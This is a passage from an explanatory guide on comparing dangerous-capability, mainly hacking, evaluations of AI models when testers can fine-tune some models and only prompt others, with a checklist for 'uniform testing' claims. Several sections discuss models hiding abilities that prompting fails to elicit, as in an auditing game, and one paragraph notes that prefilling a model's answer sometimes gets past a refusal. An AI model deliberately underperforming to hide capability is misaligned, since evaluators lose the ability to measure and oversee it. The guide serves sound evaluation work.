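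CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, just before its planned open-weight release. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the American closed models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off to reduce refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards were different, but they didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so the models were similarly free to attempt them despite the different procedures.

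UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on 41 tasks from a single benchmark, and they gave it a wider margin of error than the other models. They don't mention fine-tuning. Still, some of the gaps between models were large. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. Fine-tuning would have to add more than 11 steps to close that gap, and it might improve the American models too, so this lead is much safer to report than one of a few points.

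The choice of tasks can change a finding as much as the choice of elicitation. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that American models are pulling further ahead of Chinese ones on CAISI's scale, while the gap has stayed roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Adding fine-tuned scores to both measures wouldn't necessarily make them agree.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Qian refers to it in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay about how far Chinese models trail American ones. A combined index can place two models on one scale even if they were given partly different tests, but it can't correct for unequal effort in testing them. If one model's results came from a fine-tuned version and another's from simple prompts, the index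 would count the whole difference in scores as a difference in ability. Anyone citing the index as evidence of uniform testing should first check in Epoch's documentation whether fine-tuned versions get their own entries and who ran each test.

### Why the missing scores are not a random sample

The average of the available fine-tuned scores isn't a fair estimate for all current models, because the models that outsiders can't fine-tune tend to be the newest and strongest. A class's exam average would have the same problem if the best students' papers were lost, but not if a few papers were lost by accident. In the invented example, the two fine-tuned scores average 54. Reporting this as the typical score of current models after fine-tuning would be misleading, because D already scores higher without it.

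The gains measured on models that testers can fine-tune are also a poor guide to the gains on models they can't. A newer model may gain less because it has fewer ordinary failures to fix, or more because it has more ability that could stay hidden without fine-tuning. Testers therefore can't assume that the usual gain is a cautious estimate.

Statistical methods for estimating missing scores don't solve this problem. CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4's score on one hacking benchmark from its results on a subset of the tasks. This was possible because other models' results showed how hard the remaining tasks were. No fine-tuned version of C has attempted any of the tasks, so the tester can't use the same method. The tester would have to assume that fine-tuning affects C as it affects A or B, without knowing whether it does.

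Uneven access can also make a cooperative developer look worse. Suppose a score of 60 marks a dangerous level of ability. Model A scores 40 with prompting alone and 56 after fine-tuning, while model C, which the tester could only prompt, scores 50. Comparing their best scores makes A look closer to danger than C, but only because A's developer allowed fine-tuning. If results like this reach the news, other developers will have a reason to refuse fine-tuning access.

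Whether the comparison is unfair depends on who can fine-tune model A. If A's developer sells fine-tuning to the public, anyone with an account can get the extra 16 points, and the higher score reflects a real risk. If the developer gave access only to the tester, by private agreement, customers can't reach 56 and the score doesn't describe the product they use. The tester should state next to the score which case applies, and should name the developers that refused access as prominently as the ones that granted it.

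### Stronger prompting and tools

A tester who can't fine-tune a model can put more effort into other methods, such as improving the software that supports it. UK AISI compared basic agents with the best agents that outside developers had built, using SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The gap was widest in late 2024, when better supporting software raised the average success rate by almost 40%. For much of the period, even the newest model with basic software did worse than the previous generation's best agent. The gap has narrowed in more recent results, but UK AISI couldn't tell whether better software had stopped helping, the benchmark had become too easy, or outside developers hadn't yet built good agents for the newest models.

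This approach errs mainly by missing abilities that only training would bring out, so the estimate may be too low. It can also make the comparison uneven if the tester puts more work into prompting one model than another. If the tester spends 40 hours on prompts for D and 5 hours on prompts for A, D's score reflects the extra work. Giving A the same 40 hours might raise its prompted score from 40 to 50, which would shrink its fine-tuning gain from 16 points to 6. In that case, 10 of the original 16 points came from weak prompting.

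Some prompting methods are also disappearing. When Google Cloud released Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 21 July 2026, it stopped letting customers change three sampling settings for those models: temperature, top-K and top-P. A language model normally picks each piece of text at random, choosing more likely pieces more often. Temperature controls how often it picks unlikely pieces. Top-K restricts it to the K most likely pieces, and top-P restricts it to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to P.

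Testers use these settings to make answers more consistent, or to vary repeated attempts more so that at least one might succeed. Google's service ignores custom values on these two models without returning an error, so a tester who sets the temperature to zero for every developer's model might wrongly report that the settings matched.

With its two July models, Google also stopped accepting requests that begin the model's answer, and such requests now return an error. After a chemistry question, for example, a tester might start the model's turn with "Concentration:" so that the model continues with a number rather than a paragraph. This can fix the same formatting failures as fine-tuning, and it sometimes gets past a refusal. Testers can fine-tune Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but as of 23 November they had neither method for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

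Testing is probably fairest when testers use each developer's recommended settings, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4, and ask for the answer format in the prompt. If they write the start of the answer for models that allow it, those scores need a note saying so.

### An older model from the same family

Another option is to measure how much fine-tuning improves an older model from the same developer and add that gain to the newer model's prompted score. If fine-tuning raised an older model from D's developer from 45 to 57, adding the 12-point gain would put D at about 70.

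The main error in these comparisons is counting the same improvement twice. Developers often make a new model by training an old one further. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. If a tester measured the gain from fine-tuning Kimi K3 and added it to Kimi K3.1 Pro's prompted score, part of that gain might already be in the newer model. The estimate will probably be too high for ordinary mistakes, but it could be far too low for an ability that the newer model hides, because the older model may not have had that ability at all.

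A tester can check the method on two model generations that can both be fine-tuned, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash. The tester measures the gain from fine-tuning 3.5 Flash, uses it to predict the fine-tuned score of 3.8 Flash, then fine-tunes 3.8 Flash and compares the result with the prediction. If the prediction is 9 points too high, an estimate for Gemini 4 Hydrogen made the same way needs a margin of at least 9 points. The tester can repeat the check with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite. Two checks are few, and neither covers the jump from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4.

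The method requires a recent, related model that can be fine-tuned. The gain from fine-tuning Claude 3 Haiku would be almost useless for estimating the gain from fine-tuning Claude Fable 5.2.

### An open-weight model of similar ability

The tester could instead find an open-weight model that scores about the same as the closed one when prompted, fine-tune it, and assume that the closed model would gain as much. Testers have better open models to choose from than they used to. Franzen reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and that Moonshot planned to publish its weights on 4 November 2026. A tester should confirm that the weights are available before building a study around them. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 3 trillion weights take up about 6 terabytes at two bytes each, so few outside groups could afford to fine-tune it.

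This method's main weakness is that models with equal prompted scores can gain very different amounts from fine-tuning. In the auditing game, Cedar's prompted scores resembled those of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so using Llama to estimate Cedar's fine-tuned score would have missed nearly all of Cedar's hidden capability.

Whether two models have similar ability also depends on the test. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6, but in a long simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped further, matching Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but doing worse than Sonnet 4.5 in the long attack. A tester who used the short tasks to choose a stand-in for a study of long ones would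 have chosen the wrong model.

Developers' own benchmarks can mislead in the same way. DeepSeek's V4 model looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but it was closer to the older GPT-5 on CAISI's tests, some of which were non-public. UK AISI suggests that developers behind the frontier may optimise more heavily for popular benchmarks. A model optimised this way could score well when prompted but improve little with further training.

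The tester can reduce these errors by matching models on private tasks of the same subject and length as the final test, and by training two or three open-weight models instead of one. If their gains are 4, 7 and 15 points, the spread gives some idea of how uncertain the estimate is. UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it didn't try elicitation methods specific to them, so a stand-in chosen from its results might be somewhat stronger than it looks.

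### Putting limits on the missing scores

Every estimate has a serious weakness, so reporting a range is often better. In the invented example, training added 16 points to A and 6 to B. The tester might first assume that C and D would each gain between 0 and 16 points. Zero is a safe lower limit for the best score because people could keep using the untrained version of C if training made it worse. The tester could then make the stronger assumption that C and D would gain at least as much as B, which narrows the range to between 6 and 16 points.

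| Model | Highest measured score | Range with a gain of 0 to 16 | Range with a gain of 6 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 (fine-tuned) | 56 | 56 |
| B | 52 (fine-tuned) | 52 | 52 |
| C | 50 (prompted) | 50 to 66 | 56 to 66 |
| D | 58 (prompted) | 58 to 74 | 64 to 74 |

A comparison is settled if the same model comes out ahead for every pair of values in the ranges. Leaving chance aside for the moment, the results are:

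| Comparison | Gain of 0 to 16 | Gain of 6 to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A ahead | A ahead |
| A and D | D ahead | D ahead |
| B and D | D ahead | D ahead |
| B and C | Open | C ahead |
| A and C | Open | C ahead or level |
| C and D | Open | Open |

With the wider range, D ranks above both A and B, but C could rank anywhere from first to last. With the narrower range, C ranks above B and at least ties with A, but only because of the assumed minimum gain of 6 points. C can overtake D only if it gains over 8 points more than D does. If every combination of gains were equally likely, this would happen 12.5% of the time with the wider range and 2% with the narrower one. The data don't show that the combinations are equally likely, so these percentages only illustrate how much the assumed range matters.

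The tester also has to decide whether to carry over the gain in points or the share of failed tasks that training fixed. A failed 60 tasks when prompted, and training fixed 16 of them, or 27%. B failed 54, and training fixed 6, or 11%. Applying those percentages to the tasks that C and D failed gives C a score of about 56 to 63 and D a score of about 63 to 69. D had fewer failures to fix than A, so its upper limit is 5 points lower than if A's gain in points were added. A careful tester would calculate the ranges both ways and report any conclusion that changes.

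### The danger line

No measured score reaches the danger line at 60, whether the tester reports prompted scores or best scores, but this doesn't show that all four models are safe. If fine-tuning adds 0 to 16 points, both C and D could cross the line. If it adds 6 to 16, D crosses it in every case and C might.

The tester can most usefully report how large a gain would change the conclusion. D needs 2 points to reach the danger line of 60, while C needs 10. These figures don't depend on any assumed limits, and readers can judge for themselves whether such a gain is likely. The tester could write, "D scored 58 when prompted. We could not train it. A gain of 2 points would take it to the danger line."

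The measured scores are also uncertain because of sampling error. For a score near 50% on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or about 5 points. D's 58 and A's 56 are both less than one standard error below the danger line, so the tester can't confidently place either under it. Under the narrower range, D's lowest value is 64, but it would be 59 if D's true prompted score were 53 instead of 58.

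Most of the rankings could also be due to chance. The difference between two scores has a standard error of about √(5² + 5²), or 7 points, so it must be at least about 14 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. A's 4-point lead over B after training is well short of that. D's smallest possible leads under the narrower range, 8 points over A and 12 over B, are also too small. The only gap in the study that is large enough is D's 18-point lead over A when both are prompted.

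Because the models attempted the same tasks, comparing them task by task may reduce the error, as it does when a tester compares one model before and after training. Using more tasks would also help, but if the true scores of A and B differ by 4 points, the tester would need about 1,200 tasks to distinguish them at the 95% standard.

The observed gains are just as uncertain. Each has a standard error of about 7 points, so B's true gain could easily be zero instead of 6, and A's could be well over 20 instead of 16. Even without sampling error, two gains are a poor guide to how small or large a gain can be. If C's gain came from the same pool as A's and B's, each of the three would be equally likely to be the largest, so C would gain more than 16 points one time in three. The chance that C and D would both fall between 6 and 16 is only one in six. C and D probably don't come from the same pool,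 because the models that developers keep closed to fine-tuning differ from the ones they open.

Published results give a wider range, from almost no gain in hacking for gpt-oss-120b to about 35 points for Oak. With gains in this range, C could score as high as 85 and D as high as 93. The tester can conclude little from a range this wide, but it is the right one to use if the tester has reason to suspect that C or D is hiding an ability. For an ordinary comparison, the tester can report the narrower ranges as "what would happen if C and D responded like A and B" rather than as limits.

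### A checklist for claims of uniform testing

Testers often write that they evaluated every model "under the same conditions". These questions help a reader find out which conditions were the same. A bad answer to question 3 or 10 is enough to reject a ranking, while the other answers mostly show how cautiously to treat it.

1. Which models did the testers include? Look for full names, versions and dates. If a developer's newest model is missing, the results describe the models the testers could get.
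2. What exactly was the same? It could be only the tasks, or also the tools, the token budget, the number of attempts and the hours spent on prompts.
3. Did the testers fine-tune some models and not others? If so, the fine-tuned scores need their own column. A single ranking that mixes them with prompted scores isn't a uniform test.
4. Why is each fine-tuned score missing? A refusal by the developer, a failed job and a decision not to ask are different facts, and only a refusal reflects the developer's policy.
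5. Did any service ignore or reject a setting? "Temperature 0 for all models" can't be true of Gemini 3.6 Flash.
6. Which safeguards were active? One model may have run in its public form and another in a version with fewer refusals. The number of refusals for each model shows whether this mattered.
7. If the testers trained several models, did they match the data, the number of passes and the rule for stopping, and did they list the settings they couldn't see?
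8. Are any scores estimates? The testers should mark them, explain the method and show how well it predicted a trained score they could measure.
9. What does the margin of error include? Most margins cover only chance variation in the results. They don't cover the effect of training that nobody carried out.
10. How large a gain would change the main conclusion? Subtract the untrained model's score from the score it would need. If the answer is 2 points, as it was for D, the claim depends on the missing training. If it is 40 points, the claim is much safer, though a model that is hiding an ability could still overturn it.
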